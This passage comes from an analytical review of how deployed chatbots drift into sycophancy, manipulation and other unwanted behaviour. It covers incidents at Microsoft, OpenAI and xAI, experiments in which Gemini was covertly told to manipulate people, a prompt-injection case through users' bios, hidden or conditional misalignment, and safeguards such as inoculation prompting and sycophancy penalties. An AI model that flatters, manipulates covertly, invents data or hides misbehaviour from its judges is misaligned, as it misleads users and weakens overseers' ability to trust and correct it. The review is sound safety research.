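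In all of these conversations, the researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal of moving the participant towards a particular choice. In one version, they told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they told it to pursue the goal without deceiving people or making things up. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. The petitions and investments weren't real, but participants didn't know that until the end.

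An AI judge checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they hadn't. The lower rate matters more for drift because the model used these tactics without being told to, although it had been told to win people over covertly. The study has no condition in which Gemini simply answered questions, so it doesn't measure how often the model manipulates people by default.

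Both versions of Gemini changed more minds about policy than the cards did, but the version that used tactics over three times as often as the other was not significantly more effective. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings, such as their sources of information.

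These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Fear and guilt may put people off, or the model may have used these tactics because participants were already resisting. An experiment that assigned tactics at random could distinguish between these explanations.

Given these results, a developer has to measure separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how well they work. A model that dropped its clumsy appeals to guilt could score much lower on the first measure and still change just as many minds. Measuring only changed minds would also count those changed by honest arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their second measure persuasive efficacy, not manipulative efficacy. A model's failed attempts at manipulation still count as harm in process.

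The effects varied with the subject and the country. Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A safety test on one subject in one country is therefore weak evidence about a different subject in another country.

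The researchers measured what people believed and did, but not whether they approved of replies that contained manipulative tactics. A company that rewarded its model for changing minds might teach it to sow doubt, but the study gives no reason to think that rewarding it for thumbs-up ratings would too.

### From approval to training

People clearly show some bias in which answers they approve of. The bias is weak in most comparisons by annotators and stronger when people judge advice about their own lives or can't check an answer. But it can change a model only if a company trains on those judgments, and most of these studies didn't train a model.

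Sharma and colleagues looked at the training of a commercial model, Claude 2. As reward training went on, the model more often praised writing that the user said they liked and repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. Yet when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. The same reward model can have opposite effects, depending on how a developer uses it and which answers it has to choose from.

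Claude 2 was also already sycophantic when its reward training began, so pretraining or example answers had probably contributed. That training could have removed the sycophancy by strongly penalising it, but didn't. Training on approval may therefore do as much harm by failing to correct a habit learned from text as by creating a new one.

Cheng and colleagues write that training on users' immediate satisfaction has likely already pushed models towards appeasement. This is plausible, and Wen and others showed that a similar process can happen with real evaluators. But the high endorsement rates of the 11 models can't confirm it, because a model could also have learned to side with the user from its pretraining text or from the example responses it was trained to imitate. To test this, a company would have to train copies of one model with different weights on user approval, as Meta did with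 hearts, and count how often each copy endorses a bad plan.

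## Incidents in deployed systems

Few companies publish tests like Meta's, in which real users try several versions of a model trained in different ways. Most of what outsiders know about drift in commercial chatbots comes from explanations that companies gave after embarrassing incidents. These incidents are weak evidence about causes because several things usually change at once. An incident can still point to a cause if the company discloses what it changed and the behaviour stops when it reverses the change.

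### Tay and Bing chat

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to talk like a teenage American girl. A few hours after the launch, a post on the message board 4chan encouraged people to bombard Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. According to news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, many of them abusive. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets and took the bot offline. In an apology reproduced by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, the company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

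Many of the worst tweets from the Twitter bot Tay involved no learning, although people often say it learned racism from Twitter in a day. Tay had a function that repeated whatever a user typed after "repeat after me", and a report in the AI Incident Database attributes many of the very bad replies to this function. Tay generated other replies without being asked to repeat them. For example, it called Caitlyn Jenner a hero in one tweet and denied that she was a real woman in another.

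Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of Tay's tweets were repetition. Microsoft had expected the bot to improve through contact with users, so something in it may have changed during the day, but the company didn't explain what. Tay is therefore weak evidence that abusive messages change a model, and it also worked quite differently from today's chatbots.

In February 2023, Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot, a modern language model, to a limited group of testers. The chatbot argued with users and sometimes sounded hurt. Newman's *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI* quotes a reply in which it accused a user of trying to deceive and annoy it, and added, "I have been a good Bing." GeekWire reported that a conversation with the chatbot unsettled New York Times columnist Kevin Roose so much that he couldn't sleep.

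Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, reported the problem in chats of 15 or more questions. The company believed that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. Both causes lie in the context, and Microsoft considered adding a tool that would let users clear it and start again. Such a tool would not help if the model's weights had changed. By 22 February, less than a week after making what the Associated Press (2023) called major fixes, Microsoft was bringing the chatbot to its phone apps.

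Microsoft's explanation is plausible but incomplete, and it is only what the company believed at the time. Confusion about which question to answer would explain a muddled reply better than one that sounds hurt. The model must have learned to write in that tone during training, even if it took a long chat to bring it out.

In the same week, 71% of testers' ratings of Bing's answers were thumbs-up. A figure like that mostly reflects ordinary searches, so it can stay high even when a few long conversations go badly wrong.

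### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem two years later, but this time user ratings had helped train the model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI monitored the update for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

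The update changed the model's weights through new post-training. OpenAI says the changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it now believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

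An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without either signal changing. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering answers 0.1 lower than candid ones, while user ratings score them 0.4 higher. If training uses only the primary signal, flattery loses by 0.1. If the company gives the primary signal 70% of the weight and user ratings 30%, the gap becomes:

0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.4 = +0.05

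If a base policy flatters in 30% of its answers, that rate would fall to about 21% under the old reward at β = 5 but rise to about 35% under the new one. Several changes could also each leave the gap slightly negative and make it positive only when combined. That would fit OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company normally tests changes separately and then combines them into one model.

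OpenAI tested the combined model too. The results of its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company was researching how models mirror users and how users come to rely on them emotionally, but this work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that compared results for a small number of users given the new version with results for the old one. The users given the new version seemed to like it.

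That result was much less reassuring than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. A model trained this way should do well in those tests even if its advice hasn't improved.

The only warning came from some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model. They reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the model anyway because its metrics were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since adopted new rules for approving releases.

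We can be confident that the update caused the change, because the behaviour appeared with it and restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers. It is less certain which part of the update was responsible. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer explanation that followed, it blamed several changes, including those to memory, and described this as an early assessment.

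To find the cause, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time. Neither explanation reports such a test. The thumbs-up reward is still the most likely cause, since the theory predicts this effect and Meta's hearts had similar flaws. This is an inference, though people often cite the case as proof that user ratings made ChatGPT sycophantic.

Restoring the old version didn't end the complaints. In September 2026, some users still found ChatGPT as flattering as ever, though the TechRadar reporter who wrote *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* ran five tests that suggested otherwise. One bad update at one company also can't explain a wider trend across language models. A Stanford review found that almost half of the weaknesses researchers had reported in these models disappeared, on average 16 months after the first paper about them. But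 agreeing with users was one of three that had grown, according to Губайловский in the Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*.

### Grok and the posts around it

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where it replies to users' posts. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames and called itself "MechaHitler", a name that Maginative traces to a villain in the video game Wolfenstein 3D.

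xAI blamed the instructions it had given the model. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company explained that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back some old instructions. They stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible and identified three. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending the politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply like a human and be engaging.

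Grok's input included earlier posts in the same thread. If those posts were hateful, following an instruction to match their tone meant writing a hateful reply. On this account, Grok was copying the posts in its input, and its weights hadn't changed.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying language model. Musk seemed to disagree, writing on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". PC Gamer reported that he had earlier called Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and blamed a "system prompt regression".

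These explanations can be reconciled. The new instructions better explain the timing, because text that the model had trained on months earlier can't by itself explain a change that began overnight. But instructions to be blunt and match the tone of a thread don't mention Hitler. The model could write as "MechaHitler" only because it had learned about such characters from text and its post-training didn't stop it from playing one in public.

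Two facts weaken Musk's remark as evidence. PolitiFact notes that Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, so Musk may have been describing a different model from the one that wrote the posts. The remark also suited a view he already held, since he had called the data behind other companies' models "garbage" and announced plans to retrain Grok on statements he considered politically incorrect but true.

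xAI's account has gaps too. Removing lines from a prompt and watching what happens is a good way to find a cause in the context, and it's more than OpenAI reported doing for GPT-4o. But xAI published its conclusions without the results. Some of the Nazi references also appeared without any prompting from users, which mirroring explains less well. And the company had changed Grok's public instructions over the previous weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. A version of that line stayed in the prompt after the episode, with a requirement for evidence, so xAI apparently didn't consider it the culprit.

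Outsiders could learn more by giving another company's model the same instructions and threads. If it behaved much better, something in Grok's training must have contributed. One expert told Engadget, in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that it was hard to say for sure without knowing what was in the training data. According to the same article, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt in May 2025, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. By xAI's account, then, a change of prompt is enough to give Grok a strange fixation.

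The July posts soon affected Grok again, this time through web search. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found a viral meme about it calling itself "MechaHitler", and gave undesirable answers based on the meme. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and its fix, a new instruction in the system prompt not to rely on outside sources about the model's own identity. xAI later extended the instruction to cover cases where a user asks Grok to search for information about its identity.

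Here a model's bad output became news, and within days, without any training, that news was part of the model's context in new conversations. In principle, a later model could also learn the association permanently by training on web pages about the scandal, but nobody has shown that this happened.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI's account of how its models came to write about goblins is the most detailed explanation a company has given of an unintended habit in its models. The harm was trivial, which may be one reason OpenAI could be so open about it.

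After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was especially alarmed at the time, but with GPT-5.4 the increase became too large to ignore.

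The first clue was that most mentions of goblins came from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the mentions had come from an internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly across ChatGPT's responses.

The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explains part of the pattern. To find what explained the rest, OpenAI compared answers to the same task from reward training, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with those words.

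That percentage gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It also doesn't show that the reward favoured the word itself, since answers with goblins in them may have scored well for being more playful. The reason for the scores hardly matters to the spread of the habit, which depends only on the scores themselves in Shapira and colleagues' theorem.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in place, but mentions of goblins also became more common without it. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion, though from a much lower starting point without it. The habit had spread from one prompt to others, as can happen when all prompts share the same weights.

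The parallel rise could also have come from another part of training that favoured goblins everywhere. But the Nerdy reward stood out in the audit, and OpenAI found a second way the habit could spread. Developers reuse answers that models write during reward training as examples for later training. Once the reward had made goblins common in those answers, training on those answers made the next model more likely to mention goblins. The examples used for GPT-5.5 also contained gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

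This loop resembles those studied in research on model collapse, except that a reward had selected the habit before any copying began. It also explains why the habit outlasted the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI retired in mid-March 2026. Mentions of goblins then dropped in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it, because GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model not to mention the creatures. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered the data.

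OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test. Still, the evidence is much better than for GPT-4o, because the company could identify a particular reward, measure its bias towards goblins and watch the habit grow during training. A reward for a writing style caused the habit, and users' complaints helped to uncover it. OpenAI doesn't report that any person liked the goblins, although the case is sometimes grouped with GPT-4o as an example of learning from approval.

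### Incidents since mid-2026

ChatGPT began swearing in August 2026, which surprised some users. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a chat about an animated series in which the model used the f-word about one of the characters, although the journalist had written nothing stronger than "God damn". The journalist's colleagues and people on Reddit had also noticed ChatGPT swearing.

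Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026), a Russian report, suggests that ChatGPT was matching the tone of the conversation when it swore. OpenAI had just updated its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, and the rule against swearing was only a default that context could override. But the report points out that the swearing also coincided with free users' move to a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI hadn't confirmed any cause. If OpenAI meant to make the model less prim, the change wasn't drift, but the screenshots can't show whether it did.

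Swearing has also turned up in the reasoning that models write before they answer, which users rarely see. For *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026), the model-testing company Vals AI searched 200,353 runs by 102 models. Fourteen models swore, and six of them used the f-word. All six were released in mid-July 2026 or later. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore most often, in 8.2% of its runs. The runs were benchmark tests rather than conversations with customers, but customers can use most of the models.

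An earlier post, Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), examined one model from Thinking Machines. The model used the f-word in 50 of 2,655 runs, usually late in a long run that went on to fail. Two runaway runs accounted for 241 of the 316 uses, so counting words instead of runs would make the habit look far more common than it is. In another failed run, the model kept repeating that the result was the result, which Wilton's *Sweary AI* (2026) compares to the typing scene in *The Shining*. This repetition is plainly degenerate behaviour and a bigger problem than the swearing.

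TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports that runs with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs. Hard tasks produce long, unsuccessful runs, which give a model more chances to swear, so the difference doesn't mean that swearing makes models fail.

Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals reports, doesn't fully understand the cause. His working theory is that companies now train models on harder tasks, the models get stuck more often, and the language of frustrated people in the training text then resurfaces. If he's right, this incident comes closest of any here to supporting the claim that models imitate the worst of what they read.

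Ordinary post-training should discourage swearing, and the final answers did stay mostly clean. One possible explanation is that the rewards apply only to the answer or the completed task, so nothing penalises bad language in the steps before it. Outsiders can't test this guess without the training records. Swearing under pressure isn't entirely new. TechSpot mentions a bug report from December 2025 in which Claude cursed as it gave up on a broken coding challenge.

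Grok had two more incidents in August 2026. In one, it posted false and very serious accusations about Musk on X. IBTimes UK reported that users had steered it with text in their profile bios, which the software evidently passed to the model. This is called prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model will read as part of its context. The bot's behaviour changed because people deliberately exploited it, so the episode resembles "repeat after me" more than drift.

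In the other incident, Grok Lite answered some users with strings of unrelated words. One person who asked for a PDF got several paragraphs of this, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Model collapse is an unlikely explanation, although the output looked like its late stage. A collapsed model would produce nonsense for everyone, but TechCrunch couldn't reproduce the problem and Grok's replies on X were unaffected. Starting a new session often helped. A fault in the software that runs the model would fit these facts better than damage to its weights.

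The official explanation for the nonsense was a "rare temporary generation glitch". The American Bazaar attributes this explanation to the company. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, attributes it to the Grok account and adds that xAI didn't answer a request for comment. The explanation may therefore have come from the chatbot itself. Grok also attributed the accusations against Musk to a "prompt-injection glitch", and in July 2025 it had told users that Musk's "recent tweaks" had turned down its filters. A chatbot has no special access to its own code or training history, so such statements aren't evidence about the cause unless the company confirms them.

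*OpenAI flags new incidents of ‘concerning’ behavior* (Chan, 2026) describes six cases of other kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September, including a model that told itself to invent missing data. All six arose in training or evaluation before release, so they don't show what the company's customers experienced.

### The cases by cause

The table sorts the incidents by their most likely cause, because incidents that look alike in screenshots can have different causes and need different fixes.

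| Incident | Most likely cause | Did the weights change? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | Rewards that included user ratings | Yes | Strong for the update, moderate for the ratings |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | A reward for playful style, then reused answers | Yes | Strong, though without a retraining test |
| Bing's hostile chats, 2023 | Long conversations and users' tone | Not during the chats | Moderate; Microsoft's own belief |
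| Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, 2025 | Instructions to mirror other posts | No, according to xAI | Moderate; results unpublished |
| Grok's surname, 2025 | A web search that found the meme | No | Strong |
| Tay, 2016 | Users exploiting a repeat function | Unknown | Strong for many of the worst tweets, weak for the rest |
| Grok's false accusations, 2026 | Instructions in users' bios | Probably not | Moderate |
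| Swearing in reasoning, 2026 | Perhaps human text resurfacing on hard tasks | Differs between models | Weak |
| ChatGPT's swearing, 2026 | Unknown; a new model and new guidelines coincided | Yes, for users who moved to the new model | Weak |
| Grok's gibberish, 2026 | Probably a software fault | Probably not | Weak |

Human text played a part in most of these cases, but usually because the model was reading it at the time. The GPT-4o update is the only case that links a change in the weights to ordinary users' approval. None of the incidents clearly shows a model that learned from rewards to influence people covertly, as the simulated therapy and booking chatbots did. Public incidents are unlikely to reveal such a model, though, because people post screenshots of output they can see is wrong, such as slurs, goblins and gibberish. A user whom a chatbot had quietly talked out of a trip would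 see nothing wrong to post.

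## Which safeguards work, and how well

Developers can't count on public complaints to reveal subtle manipulation, so they have to prevent it in training or find it in tests before release. Safeguards exist for every stage of a model's development, but most of the evidence for them comes from small models and from problems only loosely related to flattery or manipulation.

### Filtering and rewriting the training text

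Developers can try to prevent drift as early as pretraining, by choosing the text a model is trained on. They already filter this text, though usually for other reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters that removed duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data. Beam's developers plan to add filters for individual harms later.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested more thorough methods in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), using models with 1.7 billion weights. They used two classifiers to score web pages from 0 to 5 for harmful content, and kept the higher score so that they would miss few harmful pages. They then trained models on different versions of the text and gave each model ordinary safety training.

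At that point, all the models refused almost every harmful request. Differences appeared only after further training on school mathematics problems, which undid some of the safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training. From the third row on, each version adds something to the one above it.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
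|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8 |
| With rewritten versions of pages that scored 1–3 | 33.6 |
| With refusals based on pages that scored 4–5 | 25.1 |
| With moral education | 20.0 |
| With markers on harmful passages | about 8 |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that never sees harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Rewriting keeps the information but changes how the text presents it. For example, a language model turned a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. For the worst pages, it wrote dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. The moral education texts present the same lessons in article form.

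The markers are special tokens that the researchers scattered through harmful passages. When the finished model writes, software can discard the half of the possible continuations that are most likely to lead to a marker. Adding the markers only after pretraining worked much less well, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

The effect of a filter probably depends on what it removes. Maini and colleagues removed harmful content of all kinds, which a model may need to have seen to recognise a harmful request. Their filtering result agrees with the earlier finding that models trained on some toxic text were easier to correct. It seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' experiment, in which filtering made models choose misaligned actions less often, but that filter removed descriptions of how an AI might behave.

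Maini and colleagues didn't measure flattery or manipulation, and both would be harder to filter. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful on almost any page, but lavish praise is normal in a wedding speech and becomes sycophancy only when somebody needs honest advice. A classifier that scores pages one at a time can't predict how a model will use what it learns from them.

The effect on harmless requests is also a little unclear, because the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in unnecessary refusals but its test on 300 harmless requests found none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work on pretraining data as a way to build strong safeguards, but warns that the experiments are expensive, slow and prone to error. Adding stories about well-behaved AI is cheaper, though its benefits mostly disappeared when OpenAI tried it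 on a larger model.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Sometimes a developer can't remove a bad habit from the training examples because the same answers also teach a useful skill. Inoculation prompting keeps the answers and changes the prompts. The developer adds an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, trains the model, and then uses the model without the instruction.

As with preventive steering, training has to change the weights less if the instruction already makes flattering words more probable. The model can learn to flatter when asked instead of by default.

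Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed this by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English but often still used capitals.

Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow bad habit. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced it for three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tests, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow habits, so this method wouldn't stop a model from writing insecure code.

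The prompt's wording matters, since a similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors gave no protection. Tan and colleagues think inoculation also explains why training on insecure code didn't make GPT-4o malicious when users had requested the code for a security class, because the request already gave a reason for the bad code, as an inoculation prompt would.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on sycophancy in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Gemma 2B on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user proposed a solution and the model praised it before working through the problem. The user was always right in training, but the model also learned to agree with users who were wrong.

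Most training instructions that told the model the user was right made the trained model less likely to endorse wrong answers, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the same kind of problem. But "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", and the reason is unclear. Instructions to praise the user made the trained model less effusive but mostly didn't stop it from endorsing wrong answers. Praise and agreement therefore seem to be partly separate habits, so a developer who removes the praise may not have removed the agreement.

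The researchers also trained a model on 24,000 persuasive but abusive replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people challenge each other's opinions. This directly tested whether a model learns hostility from human text. Four of five inoculation prompts reduced harassment in the finished model compared with ordinary training followed by a safety instruction, and stronger wording worked better. The model remained persuasive and even improved slightly, though the AI judge may simply have found polite replies more convincing.

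Developers can screen candidate prompts before training by measuring how much each one brings out the bad behaviour in the original model. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that brought out more of it usually gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. The screening failed for a model that had only been pretrained, probably because the model didn't follow the instructions.

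The main risk is that inoculation hides a behaviour instead of preventing it. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still make an inoculated model broadly malicious, even though the prompt wasn't used in training and doesn't ask for malice. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers taught a model an invented word for situations in which bad behaviour was expected. After fine-tuning, every test prompt that contained the word increased misalignment. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the word with an English synonym often increased it too.

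Other safeguards may have the same weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that several common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes inoculating selectively, to narrow the triggers and preserve traits the developer wants.

For sycophancy, the trigger could be something users often say. The prompts that worked told the model that the user was right, and confident users say the same about themselves. An inoculated model might correct people who sound unsure but agree with those who insist. The tests did include users who proposed wrong answers, but a message like "I know this is correct" is much closer to the training instruction. It would be easy to test whether such messages bring the sycophancy back. Both studies trained on example answers, so they don't show how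 well the method works in reward training.

### A penalty for agreeing

In reward training, a developer can adjust the reward score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model agree more with false beliefs.

Recall that reward training gives each answer a weight of e^(β × reward), where β sets how hard training pushes. Let m₁ be the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ the average weight of the correcting ones. The odds of agreement, meaning its probability divided by the probability of correction, then change as follows:

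new odds = old odds × m₁ / m₀

Now subtract a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer. This multiplies the weight of each one by e^(−βλ):

new odds = old odds × e^(−βλ) × m₁ / m₀

The odds stay the same if e^(−βλ) × m₁ equals m₀. Solving for λ gives the penalty:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already makes agreement less common, and no penalty is needed.

In the example about muscle turning into fat, the penalty is 0.2 for any β, equal to the gap between the two scores. With that penalty, training leaves the rate at which the model endorses the myth unchanged at 30%.

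When scores vary within each group, the right penalty depends on β. In the earlier case where 1% of correcting answers score very highly, the penalty is 0.83 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 2 and zero at β = 3, so a penalty tuned for a short training run may be wrong for a longer one.

The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so it doesn't change how training ranks answers within the agreeing group or the non-agreeing group. For example, a clear correction still ranks above a muddled one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the base policy, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary reward training would produce.

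But the penalty only returns sycophancy to its rate before reward training. That is a serious limit for a model like Claude 2, which was already sycophantic at that point. A developer could choose a larger penalty, but the proof would no longer guarantee that it was the smallest change needed.

The software also has to detect when the user is wrong, or it would penalise the model for agreeing with people who are right. And it has to recognise agreement, which can be as subtle as leaving out the main objection to a plan.

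Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average. Agreement could still rise for the people who most need protection. In the earlier example, where only 2% of users reward agreement with the myth, overall agreement falls without any penalty, so the rule would set the penalty to zero. The model would still endorse the myth more often than before when talking to that 2%.

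Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they point to *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which tested a similar one. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe, a simple classifier, to score how sycophantic an answer was from a reward model's activations. They then subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward.

In the main test, a language model commented on 300 poems after the user had said that they liked or disliked each one. The software generated up to 32 comments and picked the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen comments followed the user's opinion more closely with the ordinary reward but less closely with the penalty.

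This is encouraging, but nobody trained the language model on the penalised reward, and picking from 32 comments is a weak test of the probe. With training, the model might learn to give flattering answers that the probe doesn't recognise, much as the simulated booking chatbot learned a kind of deception that its judge often missed. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle, and they leave any loss of answer quality for later work.

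Earlier remedies for sycophancy reportedly failed to generalise. In one study, training on artificial examples reduced sycophancy on survey questions about language research but not on questions about philosophy or politics. In another, subtracting a sycophancy direction from a model's activations reduced sycophancy, but so did adding it. A remedy that works on one test therefore needs testing on very different questions.

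### Giving users' ratings less weight

A company can reduce the influence of users' ratings without detecting sycophancy. In the invented example for the GPT-4o update, flattery scores higher overall only if user ratings have more than 20% of the total weight. In practice, a company doesn't know in advance how strongly each signal favours flattery, and this differs between prompts and users.

A small weight can still change a model. In Meta's test, even the lower weight on hearts nearly tripled the share of replies that contained "bye". This test comes closest to testing the safeguard directly, but Meta didn't report how often each version endorsed a bad plan.

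Relying more on trained raters should help when users want to hear that they are right, but not when an error is hard for anyone to spot. The recruited annotators in Community Alignment showed little preference for responses that agreed with them, but being independent didn't help the evaluators in Wen and others' study notice convincing errors.

Ignoring users entirely would also lose useful information, since many complaints are justified. A company could have staff read the conversations that users rate poorly, instead of automatically rewarding whatever gets a thumbs-up. This would take more work, but staff could find the cause of a complaint, such as a hidden booking error.

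### Written principles

Shapira and colleagues think their results support training on explicit rules or oversight by other models, which might avoid raters' biases. Several companies already publish such principles, including OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in Claude's constitution.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people and to influence their beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments.

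Principles like these make drift easier to identify, because outsiders can compare what a model does with what its maker wanted. The principles do much less to prevent drift. OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update.

Training models on the principles themselves has had mixed results. Documents about its constitution helped Claude in unfamiliar tasks, but in the shipping experiment a few examples taught the model to choose the cheaper crew, even though it still endorsed its charter in conversation. Asking a model whether it believes in honesty is therefore a poor test of whether it will be honest.

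Rules can also reintroduce bias. The AI-written rubric for social harmony started from a respectable value but rewarded models for avoiding contentious corrections. The new Model Spec could have a similar problem. Someone who asks for encouragement about a hopeless business may want encouragement, good advice, or both, and "human intent" doesn't settle which matters more. The honesty value should rule out calling the plan brilliant, but it's too early to say whether the revision has changed how often ChatGPT gives such praise.

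### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

Before the GPT-4o update, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its progress. A model that gave bad advice to well-meaning users could therefore pass every test that could block its release.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so on the strength of testers' impressions alone, even when user ratings looked good. This would have applied directly to GPT-4o, since some expert testers had felt that something was off. The company also promised to:

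- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing by staff
- let volunteers try some models before release
- explain known limitations, even for small updates

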